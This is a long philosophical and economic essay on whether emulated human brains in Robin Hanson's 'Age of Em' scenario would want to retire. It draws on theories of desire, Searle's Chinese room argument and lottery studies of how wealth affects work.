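# Whether emulated humans would want to retire, and whether their preferences matter morally

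## Emulated humans and the dispute over their retirement

A brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular human brain that responds as that brain would. The original is the biological person whose brain the model copies. An accurate emulation would recognise the original's friends, know the original's trade and give much the same answers to the same questions. Nobody has built one, but economists and philosophers have argued for decades about how emulations would live and what others would owe them.

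Many people want to retire eventually. An emulation that behaves like the person it was copied from would presumably talk about retiring too, and might plan and save for it. Some hold that such a copy is human in every respect that matters and so wants to retire as the original did, while others hold that it is a program and wants nothing, whatever it says.

The dispute concerns emulation in a strict sense. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes and effects, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and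 opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a model trained on a weary nurse's diary might produce sentences about giving up work because the diary is full of them. An emulation of the nurse would produce them using a working copy of whatever produced them in the nurse's brain.

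### What making one would take

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson calls emulations "ems" and lists three technologies they require: scans, cell models and computers. The scan has to record which cells the brain contains and how they connect. Today, technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This method destroys the brain, and Hanson expects the first scans of people to do the same. A cell model is a set of equations for how one type of cell turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends. The computer must run billions of these models together, connected as the scan shows. Hanson thinks people will see ems coming if computers are the last of the three to arrive, but will be surprised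 if cell models are.

Zanichelli and colleagues also require recordings from living brains, because a wiring map does not show how readily each neuron fires or how strong each connection is. They want the model to control a body, real or simulated, so that researchers can compare its behaviour with the animal's. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. It may have to include neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and perhaps hormones and the non-neuronal cells called glia. It is therefore uncertain whether a copy would reproduce wishes that depend on fatigue or mood.

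By 2026 the work had reached insects. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, and wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remains out of reach. A month later Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a female fly's wiring map inside a simulated body without training it. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and sign of each neuron's links, it reached 18%. The wiring therefore accounts for some of the behaviour, but not all of it, because the network determined only how strongly an odour attracted the fly, and a rule the researchers wrote by hand chose which way it turned.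 Their model also has no neuromodulation.

Some public claims have gone well beyond such results. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced in March that the company Eon Systems had uploaded a fruit fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Within weeks, a team at the University of Washington had trained a link between a worm's wiring map and a virtual fly's body, and the fly walked. The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that this result suggests a walking body proves little about the brain model behind it when the link between them has been trained. Eon's head of engineering told the magazine that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is only about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, according to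 Zanichelli and colleagues. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote that report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects the first human brain on a computer within the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

### Hanson's scenario

Hanson published an early version of his argument in the 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First" and later expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em*. He assumes that ems exist and are cheap to make, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies standard results from economics and other sciences to work out how ems would live.

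Most of the scenario follows from cheap copying. An em is data on a computer, so anyone with a spare computer and access to the data can start a second em with the same memories and habits, which then develops separately. If a job pays ten times what it costs to run the worker, people can profit by renting computers and starting more copies, until the growing supply of workers pushes pay close to the running cost. Human wages can stay high for generations because people take so long to raise and train. Hanson estimates that nearly all em wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available. Economists call pay that just covers the cost of staying alive a subsistence wage, and for an em that cost is hardware, energy and cooling. Ems at this wage would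 be poor but not hungry or ill. They would spend their leisure in comfortable virtual surroundings but have little of it, since Hanson expects them to work perhaps twelve hours a day.

An em can also run faster or slower than a biological brain, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson puts the typical speed at about 1,000 times human, so an em would experience a century in a little over five weeks. He expects the economy to double every month or so, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He bases this growth estimate partly on how long present-day factories would need to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on the size of the earlier jumps in growth, when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. He thinks the era might last only a year or two, which an em at the typical speed would experience as one or two thousand years.

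Two further assumptions keep the ems recognisably human. The first is that engineers can copy brains and make small adjustments, but understand them too poorly to redesign them. The second is that when ems arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability, which leaves plenty of work for ems. If the second assumption fails, ems may never find jobs to retire from. The first matters more to what an em would want, because if engineers could redesign ems freely, ems might not keep any human wishes.

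### Two kinds of retirement

Hanson discusses retirement for two groups. One is biological humans, who can no longer earn wages because ems do the same work for less. As a group, they start out owning the land, shares and patents from which the em economy grows, so those with investments can live on the returns. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but their total wealth rises fast. These people stop work at whatever age they are, and nobody doubts that they have preferences or that those preferences matter morally.

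The other group is the ems themselves. An em's hardware can be replaced, but Hanson argues that its mind still ages, growing less flexible as it adapts to particular surroundings, as other complex adaptive systems do. Within "a subjective few centuries", he says, an em can no longer compete with younger ems and must retire. At the typical speed, a career of two centuries would take about ten weeks of clock time.

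A retired em can live very cheaply by slowing down. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so an em that drops from 1,000 times human speed to human speed cuts its costs about a thousandfold, and an even slower em pays less. But a slow retiree lives through few subjective years before some upheaval in the fast-moving em civilisation, and Hanson expects such upheavals to limit how long it survives.

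Most ems in the scenario would never have a long career to retire from. Hanson expects short-lived copies, called spurs, to do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and by the end of that day the spur either retires or ends, which usually means deletion. Many of its tasks take about an hour of subjective time. Hanson thinks ems would accept this calmly and regard the end of a spur as a stretch of life they choose not to remember. Because spurs do most of the work, the scenario relies heavily on this prediction about how ems would feel.

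This explains when an em would have to stop working, but not whether it would want to. An em who loved its job might resent having to retire, and one who was tired might have wanted to retire a century earlier.

### Caplan's criticism

*The Age of Em* appeared on 1 June 2016. Within days the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, published ten criticisms of it on Econlib. The first is that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. Hanson writes that he will set aside whether an em is conscious, or is the same person as its original, and will describe only the society that ems would form. Caplan replies that the whole book assumes, without argument, that ems are just as human as the rest of us. As evidence, he says that Hanson writes little about the lives of biological humans in the em era and calls ems the reader's "descendants", a word Caplan thinks almost everyone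 else would reserve for biological humans.

Hanson replied to readers beneath the review on 9 June, and answered Caplan point by point in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He treats the charge as a complaint about language and emphasis. He says that a book that avoided words like "people" would be unreadable, and that very little happens to biological humans during the period he describes. This is a fair defence of his forecasts, because predicting that ems will work in teams or grow inflexible with age requires only the premise that they behave as their originals would. But Hanson also judges the em world good, partly on the utilitarian ground that so many of its inhabitants would find their lives worth living. That judgement assumes that ems' lives can go well or badly for them, which calling them "people" for convenience does not establish.

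Two of Caplan's other points bear directly on em retirement. He argues that employers would copy docile workaholics and that they could treat ems as slaves. He also scorns the idea that an em economy would double every month, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson answers that the same doubts would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. I think Caplan is more convincing on growth, because monthly doubling is a bold figure that rests on two rough estimates, but what an em would want does not depend on how fast its economy grows.

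### Three questions

The dispute over em retirement involves three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Whether an emulated human, or "em", would want to retire depends on what wanting is, which human reasons for stopping work would still apply to an emulation, and whom employers chose to copy. If ems existed, offering them retirement and seeing who accepted could settle part of the question.

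An emulated human (em) could prefer retirement, in the minimal sense of having a standing tendency to choose it over work, even if the em were not conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone would then have a reason to satisfy that preference for the em's own sake. Offering ems retirement and counting how many accept would not resolve this disagreement.

Whether anyone would let ems retire depends on who owns the hardware, what the law requires and how much a slow retirement costs. An employer who regarded ems as machinery might still promise them retirement if the promise made them work better, while an employer convinced that they were people might still switch them off to save the rent on the computer.

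## Whether a program that copies a brain can want anything

An em can want to retire only if it can want something. The usual argument that it can has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a person wants depends on the functional organisation of the brain, which is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever material makes up those parts.
2. An accurate emulation preserves that organisation.
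3. So an accurate emulation begins with the same wants as its original.

Hanson relies on this inheritance argument. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him where artificial intelligences would get their desires, since human desires come from biology. Hanson answered that programmers can write desires into an ordinary program, whereas ems would inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans" (spaghetti code is programmers' slang for code too tangled to follow). He expects ems to have mostly the same range of desires as people, including some that are no longer useful. For example, an em might still look forward to dinner even though it runs on electricity and doesn't need food.

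Engineers who knew how each type of brain cell handles signals could copy a nurse's wish to retire without knowing where in her brain it lies. In a talk about his book, Hanson compares making an em to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same job. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Making an em would be like the second method, which works even if nobody understands the program.

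The argument covers only the wants an em starts with. Hanson points out that an em would remember being the original until the moment of the scan, so people would have to convince it that it was the copy. Suppose the nurse is scanned a month before she plans to stop work. Her em would wake up expecting to stop in a month. Like her, it would say "I want to retire", but "I" would refer to the em, whose savings and employer might be quite different from hers. Some of its wants could change within minutes of learning that it was the copy.

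### Whether the copy preserves enough

An accurate emulation preserves the brain's functional organisation almost by definition, since that is what separates an emulation from a simulation. An essay from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, describes the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a "perfect upload", in which every relevant component of the brain has a counterpart that does the same job. It is still uncertain whether engineers could make one, and which components are relevant to wanting.

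In his talk, Hanson sets a looser standard, which is that the model would have the same input-output behaviour as the brain. Two machines that work differently inside can give the same outputs for an hour, and may diverge only later. This matters for retirement because the wish to stop working often builds over decades. An em might match its original in a week of tests and still lack some slow process that makes people weary of a job after thirty years. Engineers could run the em at 1,000 times human speed and watch it live ten years in less than four days. But they would have nothing to compare it with, because the original would not have lived those years yet, and never would if the scan had destroyed the brain.

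Some wants also involve the body as well as the brain. Hunger depends partly on signals from the gut, so an em might start with the wants of the person it was copied from but soon lose some of them if it had no simulated body to send similar signals.

### What it takes to want something

The premise that wants depend on functional organisation is harder to assess, because philosophers disagree about what a want is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its simplest form, to want something is to tend to act in ways that bring it about. But someone with a stutter tends to stutter without wanting to, so philosophers often add a role for belief. On this version, to want something is to tend to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The nurse wants to retire if she tends to pay into a pension and turn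 down new contracts because she believes that doing so will let her stop work. She still has this tendency when she is asleep, or busy with a patient and not thinking about retirement. Philosophers call a want that is inactive at the moment a standing desire.

Adding belief doesn't remove every counterexample. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way, though he doesn't want to double fault. Some philosophers prefer a broader account, on which wanting something means having enough of the tendencies that usually go together. A person who wants something typically acts to get it, enjoys the prospect of it, is disappointed without it, thinks it good and keeps noticing reasons to have it. The tennis player has at most the tendency to act.

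On either account, an accurate em would want to retire, because these tendencies are part of how a brain responds and the copy would respond in the same way. It would save money, keep returning to the subject in conversation and react badly to bad news about its savings. Philip Pettit (1998) explains in *Desire* that the account linking desire with belief and action defines desire by what it does, not by any particular feeling. So an em could want to retire in this sense even if it felt nothing. A program that only printed sentences about retirement could not, because it would have almost none of the other tendencies.

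Other philosophers think that wanting requires feeling. Galen Strawson holds that only a conscious being can desire something, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care deeply about the local weather but cannot move or behave in any way. They seem to want things, although they have no tendency to act. Declan Smithies makes this view more exact in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. He argues that to want something is to take pleasure in it when imagining it, or to have a tendency to do so. On his view, the nurse wants to retire if she pictures a morning without an alarm clock and finds it pleasant.

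Smithies supports the theory with a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man has an urge to turn on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and nothing about a working radio appeals to him. Smithies concludes that the man has motivation without desire. If that is right, an em that felt nothing would also have motivation without desire, however carefully it saved for retirement. But the man's urge is strange partly because it is unconnected to the rest of his life, while the em's saving would fit with its memories of night shifts, its plans and its complaints. Defenders of the broader account can therefore agree that the man doesn't want the radios on and still hold that the em wants to retire.

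Depression is a problem for Smithies's theory because people too numb to enjoy anything still want things. He answers that depression masks the tendency to feel pleasure without removing it. The same answer would apply to an em of a burnt-out nurse, if ems can feel at all. If they can't, the burnout has no such tendency to mask, and on his theory the em wants nothing.

Peter Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that pleasure and displeasure play a part in almost all human decision-making. An em would therefore need something that played the same role in order to make the same decisions as the person it copies, though whether the em would feel it is a question about consciousness.

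Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce action. An em has not evolved, but its organisation copies one that did, so on this view its desires plausibly keep their function, just as a duplicate key keeps the function of opening the lock. People also want many things that serve no biological need, such as victory for a favourite hockey team and probably retirement. This counts against a possible stricter view, that only a living body with needs can want anything. An em also has something like needs, since it stops without hardware and power.

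Carolyn Morillo identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, and episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Taken literally, this means an em could not want anything, because it would contain numbers that stand for dopamine but no dopamine. Timothy Schroeder agrees that the reward system is central, but thinks it produces a kind of learning and that pleasure is only one of its effects. On his theory, wanting something means using a representation of it to drive this learning. The evidence favours Schroeder on pleasure, because rats without working reward systems still seem to enjoy tastes.

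An em could learn in Schroeder's way, but only if engineers copied the reward system as well as the wiring. That system depends on dopamine, a neuromodulator, and the fly simulation that Minnick and colleagues ran had no neuromodulation. On Schroeder's theory, an em built the same way might want nothing, even if its memories let it talk fluently about its retirement.

### The simulated storm

One argument against ems having wants starts with ordinary software. A payroll program sends out pensions without wanting anyone to retire, and nobody would think otherwise if the program were a million times longer. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) gives a general reason to think that running the right program is not enough to make something want anything.

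John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The argument extends to wanting because it concerns intentionality, the feature by which a mental state is about something, and Searle lists desires among the states that have it. A wish to retire is about retirement, but on his view a symbol in a computer is about something only to the people who write or read it.

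One reply that Searle considers involves what is in effect an em, a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering the questions. He responds by replacing the computer with a man who works a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and eventually the right answer comes out. Searle says that the man and the pipes don't understand Chinese, either separately or together. Pipes laid out like the nurse's brain might likewise produce the sentence "I want to stop working", but it is hard to believe that they would want to stop.

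Searle thinks a brain simulation reproduces the formal pattern of neuron firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states, which he regards as biological, like the production of milk. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, or a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". He sees no more reason to expect a simulation of love or pain to be the real thing.

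### Replies to Searle

Searle claims that having the right program is never enough by itself for having a mind. He accepts that something running a program can have a mind, since he says people are themselves instances of any number of programs. He also says that machines made from other materials might have minds if they had the right causal powers. Calling an em software therefore describes the form of the process but leaves open what kind of mind goes with it, if any. For the same reason, the payroll program is poor evidence about ems. It makes no plans and suffers no disappointments, so it would fail almost any test for wanting, no matter what it ran on.

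Whether the comparison with a storm holds depends on what wanting is. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, because getting wet requires water. But a simulated calculator does calculate, because calculating means getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps. Searle himself grants that his adding machine has "calculating capacities". If wanting consists of a system's states interacting and guiding what it does, as the action-based theories hold, then an em that copies those interactions wants things. If wanting requires a particular chemistry, the em lacks wants just as the simulated storm lacks water. The storm example cannot decide between these views, because it persuades only people who already think that wanting requires a particular material.

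Searle anticipates part of this reply. He says many people think a computer can copy a mind, though not a fire, because minds and computers both process information. He answers that if processing information includes knowing what the information means, computers don't do it. If it only means turning inputs into outputs, stomachs and thermostats do it too, and nobody thinks they have minds. His answer works against anyone who says that all information processing is mental. It is less effective against the inheritance argument, which applies only to one very particular organisation, copied from a being that everybody agrees has wants.

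The best-known reply to the Chinese room is that the man is part of a larger system, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that any mental state inside a man must be his own. A clerk who loves his job could, with impossible speed and patience, simulate the nurse's brain in his head. The nurse's answers would all be about how badly she wants to stop working. The clerk's contentment would show that he doesn't want to retire, but it wouldn't settle whether there is someone else there who does, which is the point in dispute.

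In a brain, one neuron's firing directly affects the next. In Searle's water-pipe example, a man consults a rule book and turns the valves, so most of the causal links between the pipes pass through him. Someone who thinks that wants depend on functional organisation can object that the pipes don't have the brain's organisation. But an ordinary computer is open to a similar complaint, since a few processors look up and update the numbers that stand for billions of neurons. The objection is therefore most useful for defending the wants of ems that run on special hardware, in which a separate physical part does the work of each neuron.

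None of this proves that an em would want things in every sense that people do. But Searle's argument does not rule out wanting in the thinner, action-based sense, because he accepts for the sake of argument that the program gives all the right answers. He says it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it, but he would withdraw the attribution on learning that a program explained the behaviour. An em offered retirement would still consider the offer and respond as the original would have.

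Caplan's own forecast assumes that ems have wants in this thin sense. In a later post, he says that ems wouldn't really be conscious and would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, but he also predicts that employers would threaten them with horrible pain to make them work harder. The threats could work only if ems had a strong tendency to avoid punishment. On the action-based theory, that tendency is a desire, whether or not the em feels anything. Caplan therefore disagrees with Hanson less about whether ems would have preferences than about how much ems matter. In his second round of criticisms on Econlib, he argues that Hanson's emphasis on ems makes sense only if they are literally conscious.

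### Why anyone would build in laziness

Readers of these exchanges raised a more practical objection, asking why anyone would give a program the inconvenient human wants even if it could have them. In a comment on Caplan's original review on Econlib, Mark Bahner wrote that computers had come steadily closer to human abilities by design, and that it was very unlikely they would also acquire envy, greed and prejudice. In a comment on Caplan's later post, he added laziness to the list. He said he had put the point to Hanson, who insisted that an em had to have such traits or it wouldn't be an em. Bahner replied that in that case ems were a bad deal.

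Hanson is right about what the word means, because engineers who copy a brain without understanding it copy its faults along with its skills. In his talk, Hanson also rules out editing the em afterwards. A wish to stop working would be hard to isolate because it draws on memory, foresight and the ability to compare one life with another. A good worker needs all of these to plan a project or notice that it is failing.

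Bahner's point is about which machines people would choose to make. He expects them to build computers that drive cars, rather than ems that are good at driving. He also thinks that many people would demand legal rights for an emulated human brain, such as a minimum wage, which would make ems still less attractive to employers. If he is right, few ems will ever exist except as scientific curiosities. Hanson's forecast would then be wrong, but the inheritance argument would not be affected, because it concerns what an em would want if somebody made one. The argument does not apply to a driving program written from scratch, which has no original whose wish to retire it could inherit.

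Tom West, another reader of the review on Econlib, accepted that people might make ems but doubted that they would copy everything. He proposed keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, which he thought would solve the problems of motivating ems and fearing them. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that one could remove and leave the rest working. Dan Hill, a reader of the later post, made a similar point against Caplan by asking which component one would leave out to avoid consciousness.

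West conceded that nobody knows of such a part today, but pointed out that nobody can emulate a brain today either. He couldn't imagine researchers reaching that stage without understanding vastly better how every component of the brain works, especially since they would then have an unlimited supply of ems to experiment on. This seriously challenges the assumption that ems would remain impossible to edit, because a researcher could disable one circuit in a copy, watch what changed and start again with a fresh copy. But it doesn't show that self-awareness is a removable part. Researchers might instead find that planning and judgement depend on it, and an em without it might be a poor worker. Until they had run those experiments, an employer who wanted the nurse's skill would also have to accept her wish to retire.

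## Why people want to retire, and which of those reasons an emulation would keep

An em of the nurse would start out with her wish to retire, but people who say "I want to retire" can mean different things. The nurse may want leisure for its own sake, because she would rather be in her garden than on a ward. She may want relief from something about her job, such as sore feet, night shifts or a bad manager, and would gladly keep working if it went away. Or she may want to retire only once she has enough money, when she reaches the age at which her colleagues stop, or while she still has some healthy years left. Most people probably have a mixture of these reasons. The mixture matters because the em would still love gardening but would not have the nurse's sore feet or her pension.

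### What people do when they can afford to stop

Lottery winners provide a rough test of how much people want leisure for itself, because a big prize removes the need to earn but leaves the winner's job, health and age unchanged. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who live without paid work or could afford to. In the American and Swedish lottery studies it covers, 85–89% of winners kept working. In one of the American studies, the average prize was $7.2 million in 2026 dollars, and $5.2 million among winners who kept working. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or if they already found their jobs rewarding, and more likely to stop if they were older.

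Such comparisons can mislead, because people who buy more tickets tend to win more and may also feel differently about work. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, avoided this problem by comparing Swedish players who had the same chance of winning each sum. One group, for example, consists of 1,509 people who each won exactly one fixed prize in the same draw in December 1990, so only luck decided how much each got. The researchers used official records to follow the earnings of the whole sample, about 200,000 people aged 21 to 64, for up to ten years after the win.

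For every million kronor won (about $140,000), a winner's annual earnings fell by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. Winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the share of them in work fell by about two percentage points. They were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry. That is surprising if many of them had been tolerating a bad boss for the wage, although working fewer hours also reduces time spent with the boss.

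Picchio and colleagues also found that Dutch lottery winners reduced their hours but rarely left the labour force, according to *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026). The size of the effect is less certain. *Panel Estimation of Taxable Income Elasticities with Heterogeneity and Endogenous Budget Sets* (2025) reports an estimate by Golosov and colleagues that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. Cesarini and colleagues put the lifetime effect at only 4 to 17 cents for each dollar won, depending on the winner's age.

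Much of this gap comes from how the two teams measure the effect. The Swedish figure compares one person's after-tax earnings with the whole prize, part of which the winner will spend in old age. A prize of 100 kronor spread over thirty years provides about 3.3 kronor a year, ignoring interest. The winner's earnings before tax fall by about 1.1 kronor a year, a third of that amount. Compared this way, the two estimates are not so far apart, and by both, people use a substantial part of a windfall to work less.

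Most winners therefore want more leisure, but few want only leisure. Chan and colleagues report that many Swedish winners took unpaid leave a few weeks at a time. An em with similar tastes might ask for a shorter day or a holiday long before it asked to retire. These studies don't show whether the winners would eventually want to stop working, because most were well short of retirement age. The average player in the main Swedish sample was about 49.

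### Relief and conditions

Retirement researchers distinguish "pull" factors, such as wanting time for hobbies or family, from "push" factors, such as poor health, layoffs and pressure from an employer. Wanting relief can involve both, since a nurse with a bad back may regret having to leave the ward and still be glad to go. Chan and colleagues report that 20–30% of workers feel forced to retire, often by poor health, job loss or the need to care for someone. These people have worse mental and physical health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for differences in health, income and type of job.

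Most people don't feel much better after they retire. In one study that the review describes, about 70% of retirees showed little change in wellbeing, about 25% felt worse for a time and then recovered, and about 5% improved steadily, often after leaving stressful or unhappy circumstances. If many had been longing to escape something, more should have felt better afterwards. But the study included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it left out many of the sickest, who may have needed relief most. Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, though those who leave physically demanding jobs with little freedom often gain some.

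The timing of retirement depends heavily on conditions other than money. Cesarini and colleagues found that winning a lottery prize in Sweden had no clear effect on whether players over 50 had retired. They suggest that the pension system steers most people towards 65, the most common retirement age there, whatever they win. The result may also partly reflect their definition of retirement, which required a pension income of more than 25,000 kronor a year. A 58-year-old winner who quit and lived on the prize would have counted as out of work but not as retired.

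Custom also affects how people feel about not working. According to Chan and colleagues, unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. They still aren't working, but nobody expects them to look for a job any more. People may therefore want to retire partly because it gives them permission not to work.

Economists sometimes write such conditions into a formula. In the model in *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), people stop working entirely once the ratio of their wealth to the spending they are used to reaches a certain threshold. As they get older and death becomes more likely, their future wages are worth less to them, which may lower the threshold so that they stop with less saved. The model is theoretical and not a finding about real retirees, but it describes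 a conditional wish exactly. The person's tastes stay the same, but they come to favour stopping as the person's wealth and remaining time change.

### Pain, tiredness and boredom

Pain and illness are the reasons to retire that an em would lose most easily, since it has no joints to wear out and cannot catch an infection. Hanson writes, in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, that ems need not suffer pain, sickness or exhaustion. Ems might still feel pain, however. People who have lost a limb sometimes still feel pain in it, so an accurate copy might include pain that no longer depends on an injured body. Engineers would also decide which signals the simulated body sends to the brain, and they could include an aching back for realism or leave it out.

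Caplan predicts that owners would also inflict pain on purpose. Hanson expects this to be rare, because employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain to motivate workers now. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers tried it, and that the slave-labour systems of Stalin and Hitler used pain freely. He is right that today's workplaces are a poor guide to how owners would treat workers who cannot leave. An em under such an owner would badly want relief, but the owner would have created that wish, and the nurse herself may never have had it.

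Mental fatigue is harder to remove because it is part of how the brain works. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* cites figures from Hanson's book in which a person's mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. An hour of work would lower performance by about 6%, and six minutes of rest would restore it. The reviewer expects that ems would also need sleep, since engineers would copy the brain in enough detail to include that need. But a tired worker usually wants a break or a night's sleep rather than retirement, and an employer could provide either or restart a rested copy.

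Thirty years of night shifts may also leave the nurse with a weariness that a holiday doesn't relieve. If this weariness consists of memories, habits and expectations, her em would have all of it, but if it depends on hormones or other slow changes in the body, it might fade without that body. The em might then remember being exhausted by nursing and be puzzled that it no longer minds the work.

An emulation (em) would probably still get bored, because boredom depends on remembering that one has done the same thing many times before. Hanson's scenario could make this worse. In Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*, a podcast interview, he explained that he chose a typical speed of 1,000 times human so that an em could fit a whole career into the month or so in which the economy doubles and jobs change. At that speed, a month would feel like about 83 years to the em. Its skills would be protected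 from becoming obsolete, but a nurse's em could spend those years working on nearly the same ward.

A slower em would have the opposite problem, because it would have to keep relearning its job. Some people already face a mild version of this. In the last thirty years, tech workers have had to adjust to desktop computers, the internet, mobile phones, cloud computing and now AI. The effort of catching up with each new technology sets these workers apart, according to an article on early retirement in Fortune (2026). So an em's speed could determine whether it wanted to retire because its work never changed or because it changed too often.

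### Family, savings, time and custom

The nurse may want to retire to see more of her grandchildren. Her em would remember them and presumably love them, but at 1,000 times human speed it could hardly talk to them. If a grandchild paused for a minute before answering, the em would wait almost seventeen subjective hours, and a weekend visit would feel more than five years long. An em that slowed to human speed when it retired could spend an afternoon with its family, so it might want to retire even more than the nurse did. Much would depend on whether the family wanted it there, particularly if the nurse had survived the scan.

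Hanson expects that ems would still fall in love and form couples with each other, but rarely have children. An em whose partner and friends all worked at its own speed would not need to slow down to see them, and retiring alone would cut it off from them.

An em could keep a wish to retire that depends on savings without keeping the savings. If the nurse wants to stop once she has enough to live on, her em would keep that rule but might own nothing, and by that rule it should keep working. But it might need far less than she did, because running slowly in retirement costs little, so it might want to stop sooner than its lack of savings would suggest. The lottery studies also suggest that money alone would not make most ems want to retire.

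People near the end of a career often want to retire while they are still fit enough to enjoy retirement. An em doesn't face that kind of old age. In the economic model, its threshold for retiring would not fall over time as long as its yearly risk of ending stayed constant. An em that expected to live for centuries could delay retirement by another decade and lose little.

However, the em might not have centuries. An em that feared the upheavals Hanson predicts might want its leisure at once, while it was still running fast. A short-lived copy has only hours. If it must either retire or end when its task is done, it might choose retirement because it wants to go on existing, so its choice need not mean that it wants to stop working.

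An em would find it confusing to follow the custom of retiring at a certain age. Suppose that the nurse always expected to stop at 65 and that engineers scan her on her 64th birthday. Running at 1,000 times human speed, her em would live through another year in less than nine hours. It would then be 65 by its memories, still 64 by the calendar, and less than a day old as a separate being. It could insist that it was 65, but it would have no colleagues of that age to retire with unless other ems counted the same way.

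Ems would probably develop customs of their own. Hanson expects many to belong to teams whose members start together and end or retire together. He also thinks retirees would be invisible by default in shared virtual spaces, although anyone could choose to see them. An em that had always done what its colleagues did might want to retire when they did, but one that cared about being noticed might dread retiring.

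### Minds that grow less flexible

Hanson thinks ems would retire because minds grow less flexible with experience. Each new habit builds on earlier ones, and changing an early habit means disturbing everything that depends on it. He said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that the same thing happens in software: the more closely programmers connect new code to old, the harder both become to change, until people eventually throw the whole system away and start again.

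An em would start with the inflexibility its original had when scanned, and would become more inflexible with every year it lived. New hardware wouldn't fix this, because the em would keep the same habits. Its employer could instead hire a younger em with the same talents, perhaps even an earlier copy of the same person. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that an em's useful career might last a subjective century, which is shorter than the few centuries he allows in his book. Neither figure is based on measurement, since no human mind has run for much longer than a century.

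The analogy with software is open to dispute. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, points out that the Linux operating system began as a tool for one kind of personal computer and now runs much of the internet. More than 14,000 programmers have contributed over 20 million lines of code to its core, and he thinks this has made it far more flexible. If Hanson were right, he says, heavily modified software should age faster than software left alone, but he believes the opposite is true.

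Linux has kept changing for decades without becoming rigid, but thousands of people test it, tidy it and replace the parts that no longer work well. If engineers cannot redesign brains, as Hanson assumes, an em's mind would have to stay flexible without that help. Hanson also said on The Jim Rutt Show that brains hold up better than ordinary software, because evolution had little room to add new parts and kept reorganising the old ones. If so, the speed at which software ages is a poor guide to how long an em would last.

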